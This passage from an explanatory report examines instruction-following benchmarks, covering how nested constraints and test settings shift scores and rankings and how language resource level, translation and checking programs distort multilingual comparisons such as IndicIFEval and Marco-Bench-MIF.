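All seven models passed far fewer prompts as the depth increased:

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
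| Qwen3.6 35B | 48.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Mao and Chen suggest that models see mostly flat lists of constraints in training, which would explain the large drop at the first level of nesting. But the deeper prompts also contain more constraints, and the published scores allow a rough estimate of how many more. A model's overall constraint-level accuracy is an average of its scores at the four depths, weighted by the number of constraints at each depth. The weights that best reproduce all seven models' overall scores put about 6% of the constraints at depth 0 and about 45% at depth 3. Each depth has 150 prompts, so a prompt at depth 3 must have around seven times as many constraints as a flat one. Even at depth 1, a prompt has three to four times as many.

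Some of the fall in the table therefore comes from compounding. GPT-5.5 met 59.8% of individual constraints at depth 1 and 66.9% at depth 3, yet its whole-prompt accuracy dropped from 49.3% to 35.3%. Gemini 3 Flash's constraint-level accuracy, by contrast, fell from 43.9% to 7.9% between the same depths, which suggests that it often got the outer structure wrong and so failed the constraints nested inside it. Nesting probably causes difficulty of its own, because one early mistake can fail a whole branch of the answer. To measure how much, researchers would need to compare flat and nested prompts with the same number of constraints.

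### Constraints that models have practised

A model may also score well because its developers trained it on the kinds of constraint in the test. IFEval's few constraint types have been public since 2023. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, which introduced IFBench, found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints, doing well on familiar types and worse on new ones. Familiarity is separate from complexity, since even a single constraint can be unfamiliar.

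In the nested test, exact character counts were the hardest of the 35 constraint types, with a pass rate of 53.5% over all seven models, compared with 67.3% for exact word counts. Mao and Chen point out that IFEval includes word counts but no exact character counts, so models may have had less practice with them. Characters may also simply be harder to count, and the comparison doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

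IFBench uses 58 constraint types chosen to differ from those in common training sets. The best models now meet most of these constraints too. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by an independent testing firm, puts Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. On a test of 300 prompts, 0.4 points is about one prompt, so the three are effectively tied. Developers have had since 2025 to train for this test, so the scores don't establish whether the models would do equally well on another new set of constraints.

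### Scores change more than rankings

Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on both IFBench and ComplexIF, with reasoning turned off. The models passed between 28.3% and 51.0% of prompts on IFBench, and between 14.8% and 28.8% of tasks on ComplexIF. Each model's ComplexIF score was only 46% to 67% of its IFBench score, even though ComplexIF's constraints come from IFBench.

The order of the models changed less. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Gemma 4 31B came first on IFBench and Qwen3.6 27B on ComplexIF. With only 300 IFBench prompts, each score has a margin of error of up to about 5.6 points, so chance could account for the changes in order. The correlation is also based on only seven models, and two tests with the same types of constraint are more likely to agree than two unrelated ones. Within ComplexIF,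 the ranking of all 14 models on program-checked tasks had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on tasks with requirements such as tone and scope.

The results from Vasileva are less consistent. When the 15 models are ranked by the share of individual constraints they met, the rankings for one constraint per prompt and for eight have a correlation of only 0.28. DeepSeek V4 Pro drops from third to last and Gemini 3.1 Pro from second to eleventh. Missing answer markers, refusals and the limit on output length all contributed to such changes. Without the five models that declined fastest, the correlation is 0.88, although excluding them after seeing the results favours agreement.

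Ranking models by pass rate over all prompts gives a steadier order, which has a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking on single constraints. The correlation is high partly because the overall score includes the single-constraint prompts, and because most models pass so few of the longest prompts that the shorter ones determine the order. Test settings can matter as much as the model. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

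In these mostly English tests, a high score on simple prompts is weak evidence that a model will pass complex ones. Its rank on those simple prompts is a better guide, provided that all the models were allowed the same amount of reasoning and output. A company whose prompts contain eight constraints could use a simple test to choose which models to try, but it would still have to measure their pass rates on eight-constraint prompts.

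## What language resource level means, and the accuracy gaps that go with it

The tests in the previous section were mostly in English and did not measure pass rates for Hindi or Swahili. Researchers who compare languages usually sort them by resource level, which is the amount of text and annotated data that exists for each one. A model learns the language from ordinary text, such as web pages and books. Annotated data are examples that people have labelled for a task, such as questions paired with good answers.

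A widely used classification comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*. They looked at how much unlabelled text and how many labelled datasets about 2,500 languages had, and sorted the languages into six classes:

| Class | Unlabelled text | Labelled data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | Almost none | Most of the world's languages |
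| 1 | Some | Almost none | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Some | A few small datasets | Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu |
| 3 | A lot | Too little | Indonesian, Ukrainian |
| 4 | Nearly as much as class 5 | Less than class 5 | Hindi, Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Very large amounts | Very large amounts | English, Spanish, Arabic |

Most instruction-following tests use only three resource levels (high, medium and low), and they assign languages to those levels differently. For example, Jayakumar and colleagues treat Hindi as the high-resource language of the Indic group, Liu and colleagues call it medium-resource, and Li and colleagues put it in the low-resource group of XIFBench. A reported ten-point drop in accuracy for low-resource languages is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which languages were included.

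Web data help explain the disagreement. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. English makes up 43.37% of the archive, French 4.52%, Arabic 0.66%, Hindi 0.20% and Yoruba 0.0009%. English thus has about 217 times as many pages as Hindi, which has about 222 times as many as Yoruba, so Hindi's resource label depends on the other languages in the test.

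Liu and colleagues use a broader definition of resource level for MaXIFE. It covers the number of speakers, the language's presence online, the software tools available for it and how easily data and tools from related languages can be adapted to it. Romanian benefits from its Romance relatives, for example, while Georgian has few relatives. But similarity to well-documented languages may itself affect accuracy. Because the label combines the amount of data with relatedness, if models do worse in MaXIFE's low-resource languages, the cause could be too little data or too few relatives.

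Resource level also describes the data that exist for a language, which may differ from the data a developer used. Cohere built its Aya Expanse models for 23 languages, including Hindi but not Punjabi or Telugu. On IndicIFEval, the 32-billion-parameter version passed 70.4% of prompts in Hindi, 32.1% in Punjabi and 26.5% in Telugu. Google's slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B passed 85.0%, 75.7% and 76.0%. Most of Aya's drop therefore reflects Cohere's choice of languages, since another developer found enough data to do much better.

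### Separating data from script, grammar and tokens

Languages with little data often differ from English in other ways that can lower a score. Many use another script. Their text may also break into more tokens, since a tokeniser built mainly on English may keep "neighbour" whole but cut a Tamil word into many pieces. In languages such as Turkish, nouns take endings for number, possession and case, so an answer may contain a required keyword in a form that a simple text match misses. The grammar may also be far from that of English, for example with the verb at the end of the sentence.

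Comparing two languages rarely isolates one of these causes. Speakers of everyday Hindi and Urdu can understand each other, but the languages use different scripts. GPT-5 passed 92.8% of IndicIFEval's prompts in Hindi and 87.5% in Urdu. The script may explain some of the difference, but Hindi also has more text online.

With more languages and models, researchers can estimate the separate effects statistically. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) did this for school mathematics in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. Mathematics suits the purpose because each problem has the same correct answer in every language. They started from GSM-Symbolic, a set of 100 English word problems with changeable names and numbers. Native speakers adapted these templates to 14 other languages, and the researchers generated 20 versions of each. The languages include Icelandic, which is related to English but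 has little data, and Japanese, which has plenty of data but a very different grammar. Such mismatches make it possible to distinguish the effects of data from those of grammar.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the results of 46 model set-ups, all with open weights. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from the language's number of Common Crawl pages, its grammatical distance from English, the model's size and several other factors. For a model of average size with reasoning off, the estimates work out as follows:

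| Change in the language, other factors equal | Effect on the odds of a correct answer | A 50% success rate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 times as many web pages | × 2.2 | 68% |
| One standard deviation further from English in grammar | × 0.78 | 44% |
| More tokens than other models use for the same text | No clear effect | about 50% |

When Enevoldsen and colleagues added script to their analysis, it had no clear effect either. Model size mattered more than any property of the language. They estimate that a 32-billion-parameter model performs about as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model does in English.

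The regression only partly separates these properties. Languages further from English in grammar also tend to need more tokens (a correlation of 0.8). The regression therefore counts only whether a model uses more or fewer tokens than other models do for the same language, and the estimate for grammatical distance includes the rest of the token effect. Word structure has no separate estimate because it is part of the distance measure. Fifteen languages is also a small sample for judging several properties at once.

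Those properties accounted for 92% of the variation in how hard each language was on average, but only 23% of the variation in which models struggled with which languages. The amount of data a language has is therefore a fairly good predictor of its average difficulty, but predicting how a particular model will handle the language still requires testing that model. The models' own training data probably explain part of the remaining variation. OLMo 2, whose training text was about 90% English, scored 42 points higher in English than in the other languages on average. For EuroLLM, whose training text was about half English, the gap was 7 points.

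These estimates are for mathematics, and nobody has yet published a comparably broad analysis of instruction following. However, the test does include one formatting constraint, since models must put the final number inside a marked box. They complied 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi. Answers without a readable number counted as wrong, so part of the mathematics gap comes from failures to follow this instruction.

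### Marco-Bench-MIF: 30 languages

Zeng and colleagues provide one of the broadest comparisons of instruction following specifically. Their main results cover 20 models, and a second table gives scores by language for 25. Each score below is the mean of prompt-level and constraint-level accuracy, so it is higher than prompt-level accuracy alone. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean score in Yoruba is 62.3%, but its prompt-level accuracy is 55.5%.

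| Model | English | French | Polish | Nepali | Kazakh | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3% | 87.3% | 74.5% | 80.2% | 75.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.5% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 74.8% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 83.0% | 68.7% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.7% | 83.5% | 67.5% | 72.2% | 59.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7% | 68.8% | 52.5% | 43.5% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
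| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4% | 53.9% | 37.9% | 22.1% | 26.1% | 16.3% |
| Average of 25 models | 76.2% | 71.8% | 58.6% | 50.0% | 44.8% | 29.2% |

The paper's text reports a gap of 25 to 35 points between high- and low-resource languages, and accuracy of 50 to 60% in Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh "even for Claude3.5-sonnet". In the paper's table, only Claude's Yoruba score, listed under the misprinted code "vo", is close to that range, at slightly above 60%. Claude scores 28 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but only 15 points lower in Kazakh and 10 in Nepali. Averaged across all 25 models, the gaps for Nepali and Kazakh do fall between 25 and 35 points, while the gap for Yoruba is 47. The paper's 25-to-35-point range therefore greatly overstates the Nepali gap for the strongest models.

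Some of the paper's other examples come from the wrong column. The text compares Llama 3.3 70B's scores of 78.5% in Hebrew and 54.7% in Urdu to show that languages written from right to left cause particular trouble. But 54.7% is the model's score in Ukrainian, which is written from left to right. Its Urdu score is 73.7%, so the gap between the two right-to-left languages is about 5 points, not 24. The text also gives Aya Expanse 32B's Hindi score as 56.2%, but the test doesn't include Hindi, and that figure is for Urdu.

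The Polish scores are the oddest in the table. Polish has far more text online than Kazakh, yet Claude and GPT-4o both scored about one or two points lower in Polish than in Kazakh, and about 6 points lower than in Nepali. Smaller models did much better in Polish than in either of the other two languages, as resource level would predict. When the strongest models do badly in a well-documented language, a likely cause is faults in the prompts or checking programs for that language, which a larger model can't overcome.

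Individual models also have weak spots that resource level doesn't explain. Qwen2.5 72B scored 77.8% in Arabic but 51.4% in Hebrew, where GPT-4o reached 80.9%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 72.2% in Russian and 54.7% in Ukrainian, a closely related language in nearly the same script. Claude's scores in Russian and Ukrainian were only 3 points apart.

Zeng and colleagues say that models with 70 billion or more parameters score 45 to 60% higher in absolute accuracy than models with 8 billion, but most of the gains are smaller than 45 percentage points. Averaged over all languages and scoring methods, Qwen2.5's accuracy rises 19 points from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Llama's rises 36 points from 8 to 70 billion, though the larger model is also a later version.

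Increasing model size helps most in the middle of the resource range. From the smaller Qwen2.5 model to the larger one, the score rises by 12 points in English, 23 in Kazakh and 29 in Nepali, but only 8 in Yoruba. The gap with English narrows for Kazakh and Nepali and widens slightly for Yoruba. This may be because a larger model makes better use of limited training data but gains little when there is almost none.

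### IndicIFEval: 14 languages of South Asia

The models in Marco-Bench-MIF date from around 2024. IndicIFEval, from February 2026, includes newer ones. Jayakumar and colleagues removed or adapted IFEval prompts that wouldn't work in India, then machine-translated the remaining 490 of the original 541. They translated each keyword first and inserted it into the English prompt, so that the word in the translated prompt would match the one the program looks for. One native speaker per language then accepted or rejected each prompt. The researchers compared languages using only the 321 prompts accepted in all 14.

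This gives every language the same tasks. It also favours prompts that translate cleanly, so the gaps might be larger on a less selective set. The table gives prompt-level accuracy under loose scoring:

| Model | English | Hindi | Average of 14 Indic languages | Gap in points | Indic failure rate ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 6.1 | 2.2 |
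| GPT-5 mini | 91.9% | 88.8% | 79.8% | 12.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 85.0% | 76.1% | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 79.4% | 72.0% | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6% | 53.6% | 38.2% | 43.4 | 3.4 |

For the best models, a small gap in percentage points means that failures roughly double. Gemini 3 Pro failed 15 of the 321 prompts in English and about 32 in an average Indic language. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few English failures, but someone who writes to the model in Assamese or Telugu can expect it to break the rules about twice as often as in English. GPT-5 and Gemma 3 27B have similar failure ratios, although Gemma's gap in points is twice GPT-5's, because Gemma also fails more often in English.

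Accuracy varied by language within the group. Over all 22 models, it was 65.4% in Hindi, 49.2% in Odia and 47.1% in Sanskrit. GPT-5 also scored higher in Hindi (92.8%) than in Sanskrit (80.4%). Gemini 3 Pro did better in Punjabi, Nepali and Bengali than in Hindi, but by no more than about 2 points, within the margin of error for 321 prompts.

Jayakumar and colleagues tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which show what happens as a model grows:

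| Qwen3 parameters | English | Indic average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 65.4% | 25.8% | 39.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 75.4% | 37.5% | 37.9 |
| 4 billion | 85.0% | 54.3% | 30.7 |
| 8 billion | 88.2% | 62.7% | 25.5 |
| 14 billion | 87.8% | 71.1% | 16.7 |
| 32 billion | 87.2% | 72.8% | 14.4 |

English accuracy stops rising at 8 billion parameters, but the Indic average gains another 10 points in larger models. A developer who tested only in English would conclude that the larger models follow instructions no better than the 8-billion-parameter model. The gap between English and the Indic average also shrinks in log-odds, from 1.69 for the smallest model to 0.93 for the largest, so the ceiling on English scores doesn't fully explain why it narrows. Enevoldsen and colleagues likewise found that larger models lose less accuracy in languages with little data, even after excluding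 models that scored above 90% in English.

Jayakumar and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning raised scores by about 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap between English and the Indic languages at nearly every model size, though in the smallest model the gap fell only from 36 points to 35. In mathematics, too, reasoning helped more in languages with less data. Jayakumar and colleagues tested only Qwen3 in this way, so the size of the benefit in other models is unknown.

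The second half of IndicIFEval avoids translation. The researchers searched a collection of Indic texts for passages that already met a constraint, such as using a certain word twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a request that could have produced each passage, and native speakers checked the requests. These prompts differ from language to language and have no English version, so they can't be used to compare accuracy between languages. Gemini 3 Pro beat Llama 3.1 8B by 90.0% to 38.2% on the translated prompts but lost by 62.6% to 64.1% on these. The native prompts cover only six types of constraint, which may explain part of the reversal. But a lead of 52 points rarely disappears for that reason alone, so the two halves don't seem to measure the same skill.

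### The same model can show different gaps

Ojewale and colleagues translated IFEval into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Yoruba for a test called CL-IFEval. They used Google Translate, had at least two native speakers per language check the results, and dropped prompts that depend on capital letters, since Arabic and Hindi have none. This left 371 prompts in each language. They ran six open-weight models, and these are the strict prompt-level scores of three:

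| Model | English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 61.5% | 56.6% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.2% | 53.4% | 50.4% | 47.2% | 48.2% | 22.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% | 41.8% | 41.0% | 25.3% | 21.8% | 18.6% |

Accuracy appears to fall with resource level, but a lack of data doesn't easily explain the size of the gaps. Qwen3 8B loses 26 points between English and French, both high-resource languages, and only another 12 between French and Hindi, although Hindi has less than a twentieth as many web pages as French.

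Marco-Bench-MIF also contains IFEval prompts in several of these languages, and it includes Gemma 2 9B. The comparison below averages the strict and loose scores at both levels for both tests:

| Language | Gemma 2 9B on CL-IFEval | Gap from English | Gemma 2 9B on Marco-Bench-MIF | Gap from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9% | – | 74.4% | – |
| French | 58.7% | 21.2 | 72.5% | 1.9 |
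| Spanish | 55.6% | 24.3 | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| Arabic | 53.0% | 26.9 | 67.6% | 6.8 |
| Yoruba | 28.7% | 51.2 | 30.1% | 44.3 |

In French, the same model trails its English score by 21 points on one test and by 2 on the other. Aya Expanse 32B shows the same pattern, with gaps of 19 points and 1 point. The two tests' prompts overlap but aren't identical. CL-IFEval removes the capital-letter prompts in English as well as French, so their removal can't explain much of the difference between the tests. The most likely causes are differences in translation, cultural adaptation and checking programs. A 20-point gap in a high-resource language may therefore come mostly from the test. The Yoruba gap is large on both tests, which makes it much stronger evidence of a weakness in the models.

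### Overlapping groups in MaXIFE

MaXIFE attaches one to three constraints to each of 795 everyday requests in 23 languages. Its main score gives partial credit, so an answer that nearly meets a constraint might earn 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues call this the "loose score", but it has nothing to do with the clean-ups in IFEval's loose scoring. These are the averages for each resource level:

| Model | High (7 languages) | Medium (8 languages) | Low (8 languages) |
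|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5% | 82.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1% | 76.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.2% | 58.7% | 31.5% |

The groups overlap, even though the steps between them look regular. GPT-4o scored higher in Filipino, a medium-resource language (87.8%), than in English (86.2%). In Kyrgyz, a low-resource language, it scored 80.1%, higher than in Hindi or Korean. Quechua alone pulls down GPT-4o's low-resource average, which would be 75.8% without its score of 39.5% in that language. Claude reached 68.2% in Quechua, so accuracy in even the hardest language depends heavily on the model.

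Within the low-resource group, more data doesn't always bring a higher score. GPT-4o scored higher in Zulu (75.1%) and Malagasy (75.2%), which use the Latin alphabet, than in Tamil (73.7%) and Telugu (69.0%), which have their own scripts and much more text online. Liu and colleagues found that constraints on punctuation marks were particularly hard in Telugu, so script may matter more when a test checks individual characters than it does in mathematics.

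### African and South-East Asian languages

Each of these tests includes only a few African languages, and the results vary too much to give a single "African" gap. On Marco-Bench-MIF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.3% in Swahili, 9 points below English, and 62.3% in Yoruba. Smaller models did poorly in both languages. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, fell from 73.7% in English to 32.9% in Swahili and 19.8% in Yoruba. The Yoruba scores may somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because Yoruba writers often leave out tone marks and an exact keyword check can reject a word without them.

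*SEA-HELM* (2025) introduced a test suite for South-East Asia that includes a version of IFEval. It reported significant gaps between English and the region's languages, some of which are official languages with millions of speakers. Native speakers help plan and build the datasets, and the prompts are in the language being tested. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the developers kept both practices when they added languages and revised the statistics in 2026.

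The most recent scores come from *SEA-HELM Audio* (October 2026), which compared written prompts with spoken ones. The best score for written English prompts was 97.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 89.5% of written prompts in Indonesian and 81.9% in Tamil, an official language of Singapore. SEA-LION 4.5, an open-weight model for the region with 27 billion parameters, passed 94.3% and 87.6%. Each run had only 105 prompts, so a score near 82% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and SEA-LION's lead in Tamil amounts to six prompts.

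Spoken requests caused a much larger additional drop in scores. When software had to transcribe the request first, both models' scores fell by 40 points in Tamil and by 31 to 33 points in Indonesian. Many of those failures probably began when the software transcribed a constraint incorrectly.

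## Whether a translated constraint is still the same test

Gemma 2 9B scores 21 points lower in French than in English on one instruction-following test and only 2 points lower on another. The model is the same, so at least one test must be measuring something besides the model. A score gap between languages is evidence about a model only if the prompts ask for the same thing in both languages and are equally hard to satisfy. Researchers call this condition measurement equivalence.

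Suppose θ is a model's skill at following a rule in the language of the prompt. For a single prompt, equivalence between English and Hindi means that

P(pass | θ, English) = P(pass | θ, Hindi)

for every value of θ. A model that is exactly as good in Hindi as in English should pass both versions equally often. But researchers can't observe θ. They see only pass rates, and a lower rate in Hindi could come from a weaker model, a clumsy prompt or a program that rejects good answers. One way to find out would be to have native speakers write answers under the same rules and count how many the programs reject. Neither IndicIFEval nor Marco-Bench-MIF reports such a check, although people reviewed the prompts in both.

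Faulty prompts lower a good model's score by more points than a weak model's. If a tenth of the Hindi prompts are impossible to pass, a model that would otherwise score 90% gets 81%, while one that would score 40% gets 36%. Such faults could explain the odd Polish scores in Marco-Bench-MIF.

### Five constraints that don't translate cleanly

Hindi, Arabic and Chinese have no capital letters, so the instruction "write in all capitals" can't be applied to an answer in those languages. Greek does have capitals, although Zeng and colleagues list it with Chinese as a script where such rules don't apply. Ojewale and colleagues dropped these prompts from CL-IFEval. Jayakumar and colleagues kept them and added "Respond in English." before translating. The rule can then be applied, but the model must also answer in a different language from the prompt, which the English version doesn't require. Hindi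 accuracy on these prompts was 28 points below English, compared with 11 to 16 points for other kinds of constraint. Some failed answers to Indic-language prompts were not in English, and others were in English but broke the capitalisation rule. The larger gap therefore doesn't show that writing in capitals is harder for models when the request is in Hindi.

Some constraints require a response to start with a given word. An English street-party notice can easily begin with "Bring", as in "Bring a dish to share", but Hindi normally puts the verb at the end, so the natural sentence has "a dish" first and "bring" last. Moving the verb to the front is possible but sounds odd. Jayakumar and colleagues found that such rules were often highly unnatural or even grammatically impossible in Indic languages. A model that writes good Hindi may therefore fail the test while a model that writes more awkwardly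 passes.

A keyword constraint may require a Turkish notice to include "müzik" ("music"). In "we love the music", the word becomes "müziği", so a program that searches for the letters "müzik" wrongly fails a notice that uses only this form. The same program would accept "müzikte" ("in the music"), so the result depends on which ending the grammar requires. If the constraint instead forbids the word, the program wrongly passes a notice that uses "müziği" repeatedly.

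One of IndicIFEval's main findings is that models were good at avoiding forbidden keywords and much worse at including required ones. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that models have trouble producing the exact form of a word. But a program that accepts only one form would create the same pattern by itself, because it would fail some responses that use another form of a required word and pass some that use another form of a forbidden one. Avoiding a word is also fairly easy in English. The published scores don't show how much each explanation contributes.

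Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by splitting text at spaces may count a whole line as one word. Better software can divide the line, but tools may disagree about whether the Chinese 音乐会 ("concert") is one word or two ("music" and "gathering"). Even among languages that use spaces, the same number of words can hold different amounts of content. "In our houses" is one word in Turkish, "evlerimizde", so a 60-word maximum is looser in Turkish than in English, and a 600-word minimum is more demanding.

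A sentence counter that splits text at the English full stop will count a five-sentence Hindi notice as one sentence, because Hindi sentences traditionally end with a vertical bar (।). Chinese sentences end with a small circle (。), and Thai sentences often end with only a space.

The same fault in a program can lower a score or raise it, depending on the rule:

| Rule | Answer | What an unadapted program finds | Verdict |
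|---|---|---|---|
| Include "müzik" | Turkish notice with "müziği" | No match | Wrongly fails |
| Don't use "müzik" | Turkish notice with "müziği" | No match | Wrongly passes |
| At least five sentences | Hindi notice with five | One sentence | Wrongly fails |
| Fewer than four sentences | Hindi notice with five | One sentence | Wrongly passes |
| At most 60 words | Thai notice with 100 | A handful of words | Wrongly passes |

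The size and direction of these errors depend on the mix of rules in the test, so a team can't correct for them by adding a few points to every Hindi score.

IFEval's programs count words and sentences with NLTK, a Python toolkit. Jayakumar and colleagues replaced NLTK with the Indic NLP Library, which has splitting rules for Indic scripts. Word counts needed the change as well as sentence counts, even though Hindi puts spaces between words. A search pattern often used to count English words matches letters and digits but not Hindi vowel signs, so it splits the single word हिन्दी ("Hindi") into three. The new library makes the counts more accurate, but it doesn't make a 600-word answer equally hard to write in Malayalam and English.

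### One prompt's route into Hindi

An IFEval prompt asks for a funny haiku about moms that contains the keywords "mom" and "mother". Jayakumar and colleagues translate the keywords first, so that the prompt and the checking program use the same Hindi words:

1. **Translate the keywords.** Sarvam-Translate, a translation model for Indian languages, receives "mom" and "mother" on their own. Both come back as माँ ("maa").
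2. **Look for collisions.** A script notices that two English keywords have become one Hindi word. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then supplies another word with the same meaning, which might be माता ("maata").
3. **Insert them in the English prompt.** The request is still in English, but it now asks for the two Hindi words.
4. **Translate the whole prompt.** Sarvam-Translate turns the mixed text into Hindi.
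5. **Check by pattern.** A program confirms that both keywords survived and that the prompt states the constraints properly. The researchers repair any errors by hand.
6. **Ask a native speaker.** One person decides whether the prompt makes sense and matches the English. That person can correct a bad keyword but otherwise only accepts or rejects the prompt.

Without the second step, the Hindi prompt would have required "maa" and "maa", which is easier to satisfy than a requirement for two different words. The replacement still isn't perfectly equivalent, because "maata" is more formal than "mom" and may fit less well in a funny haiku.

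Translating keywords first also removes their context. Sarvam-Translate translated "cook" as the word for a chef, although in the prompt it referred to the activity, so the researchers changed the English keyword to "cooking".

Other errors would have changed the test completely. One prompt asks for a summary, in fewer than four sentences, of a text about quantum entanglement. The translation model left out the request and translated only the text, so any model under test would have been graded on a length limit it was never given. Another prompt asks for a German translation of a Chinese sentence without the word "heute" ("today"). In the Hindi version, the banned word became the Hindi word for "today". A German answer would never contain that word, so it would have met the constraint automatically.

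A third prompt requires the answer to end with "Is there anything else I can help with?" and forbids words after "with". The Hindi version forbids words after the Hindi for "with", but the required sentence doesn't contain that word. The researchers dropped the few prompts like this and reworded most of the others before translating them.

Native speakers accepted 97% of the translations, ranging from 440 of 490 in Assamese to all 490 in Malayalam. They corrected 61 of 200 keywords in Sanskrit and 58 in Nepali, but only 5 each in Malayalam and Urdu. Each language had only one reviewer, so some of this variation may come from how strict each reviewer was. Under the guidelines, reviewers were also to accept minor grammatical mistakes if the meaning was clear, so the check is good evidence that the prompts have the right meaning but weaker evidence that they are as easy to understand as the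 English ones.

Cultural adaptation can change the difficulty too. One English prompt asks for places to visit in Bohemia and bans names such as Karlovy and Vary. The Tamil version asks about Chennai and bans Marina, Mylapore and three other local names. A Tamil reader is more likely to want a guide to Chennai, but nobody knows whether the two bans are equally easy to follow.

### Starting from native texts

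Some translated constraints remained unnatural even after this work. The required keywords were translations of English words that a Tamil or Odia writer might have no reason to use, and a request for a set number of sentences may not suit another language. Jayakumar and colleagues therefore built the native-text half of IndicIFEval around the six constraint types that had caused the most trouble in translation: required keywords, forbidden keywords, keyword frequency, the first word, the number of sentences, and the number of paragraphs.

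For each language, about 30 keywords distinctive of particular texts were chosen, and a program found 300 to 500 suitable passages. Each constraint comes from an existing passage, so it can be met naturally in at least one way.

A Malayalam prompt applies the first-word rule to a newspaper feature on conflict between people and wild animals in Kozhikode district. The feature must begin with "Kozhikode:", which suits the task because newspaper articles often open with a place name. An Odia prompt asks for an account of a government office that uses the word for "remained" exactly twice. The program looks for that inflected form, which came from an Odia text rather than an English dictionary entry.

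However, native speakers accepted only 84% of these prompts, and only 257 of 439 in Assamese. They answered somewhat different questions from those used for the translations, so the two acceptance rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a prompt based on a native passage can be poor when a language model writes the request.

### How much machine translation changes the scores

Marco-Bench-MIF directly tests whether adaptation matters. Zeng and colleagues prepared a machine-translated version and a localised version of the prompts in Arabic, Spanish, Malay, Yoruba and Chinese. For the localised version, they replaced names and places, moved some tasks to more familiar topics and rephrased requests to suit the language. A prompt about Thanksgiving, for example, might become one about Diwali for Indian readers. Three language models voted on each localised text, and a person reviewed any that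 a majority rejected.

The abstract states that machine translation understates accuracy by 7 to 22%. Jayakumar and colleagues repeat the figure in their own paper. The averages over 25 models are much closer together:

| Language | Localised (whole prompts) | Machine-translated (whole prompts) | Difference in points | Difference for single constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.29% | 48.77% | +2.52 | +1.85 |
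| Spanish | 63.27% | 64.58% | −1.31 | +7.76 |
| Malay | 56.31% | 57.36% | −1.05 | −0.99 |
| Yoruba | 22.13% | 19.77% | +2.36 | +2.08 |
| Chinese | 55.24% | 53.60% | +1.64 | +1.48 |

Machine translation lowers the prompt-level average by at most about 2.5 points, and raises it slightly in Spanish and Malay. The Arabic difference is small but consistent, since 22 of the 25 models did better on the localised prompts, compared with 18 in Yoruba.

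The lower end of the 7-to-22-point range matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result in Yoruba, where it scored 55.45% on the localised prompts and 48.35% on the translated ones, a difference of 7.1 points. No model has a 22-point difference in any of the five languages. The largest difference at the prompt level is 10.4 points, for Qwen-Max in Yoruba. The upper end may come from misreading the Yoruba average, 22.13%, as a difference.

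GPT-4o, unlike Claude, scored higher on the translated Yoruba prompts (56.85%) than on the localised ones (51.75%). Claude therefore beats GPT-4o by 3.7 points on the localised version and loses by 8.5 on the translated one. For Yoruba, the choice of version affects the comparison between these two models more than it affects the average score.

The 7.76-point difference for single constraints in Spanish probably isn't an effect of translation, even though it looks like stronger support for the abstract. In the other four languages, the gap between constraint-level and prompt-level accuracy is almost the same for the machine-translated and localised prompts (about 22 points for each in Arabic, for example). In Spanish, it is 9 points for the machine-translated prompts and 18 for the localised ones. The two Spanish sets may contain different numbers of constraints, or the team may have calculated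 their scores differently.

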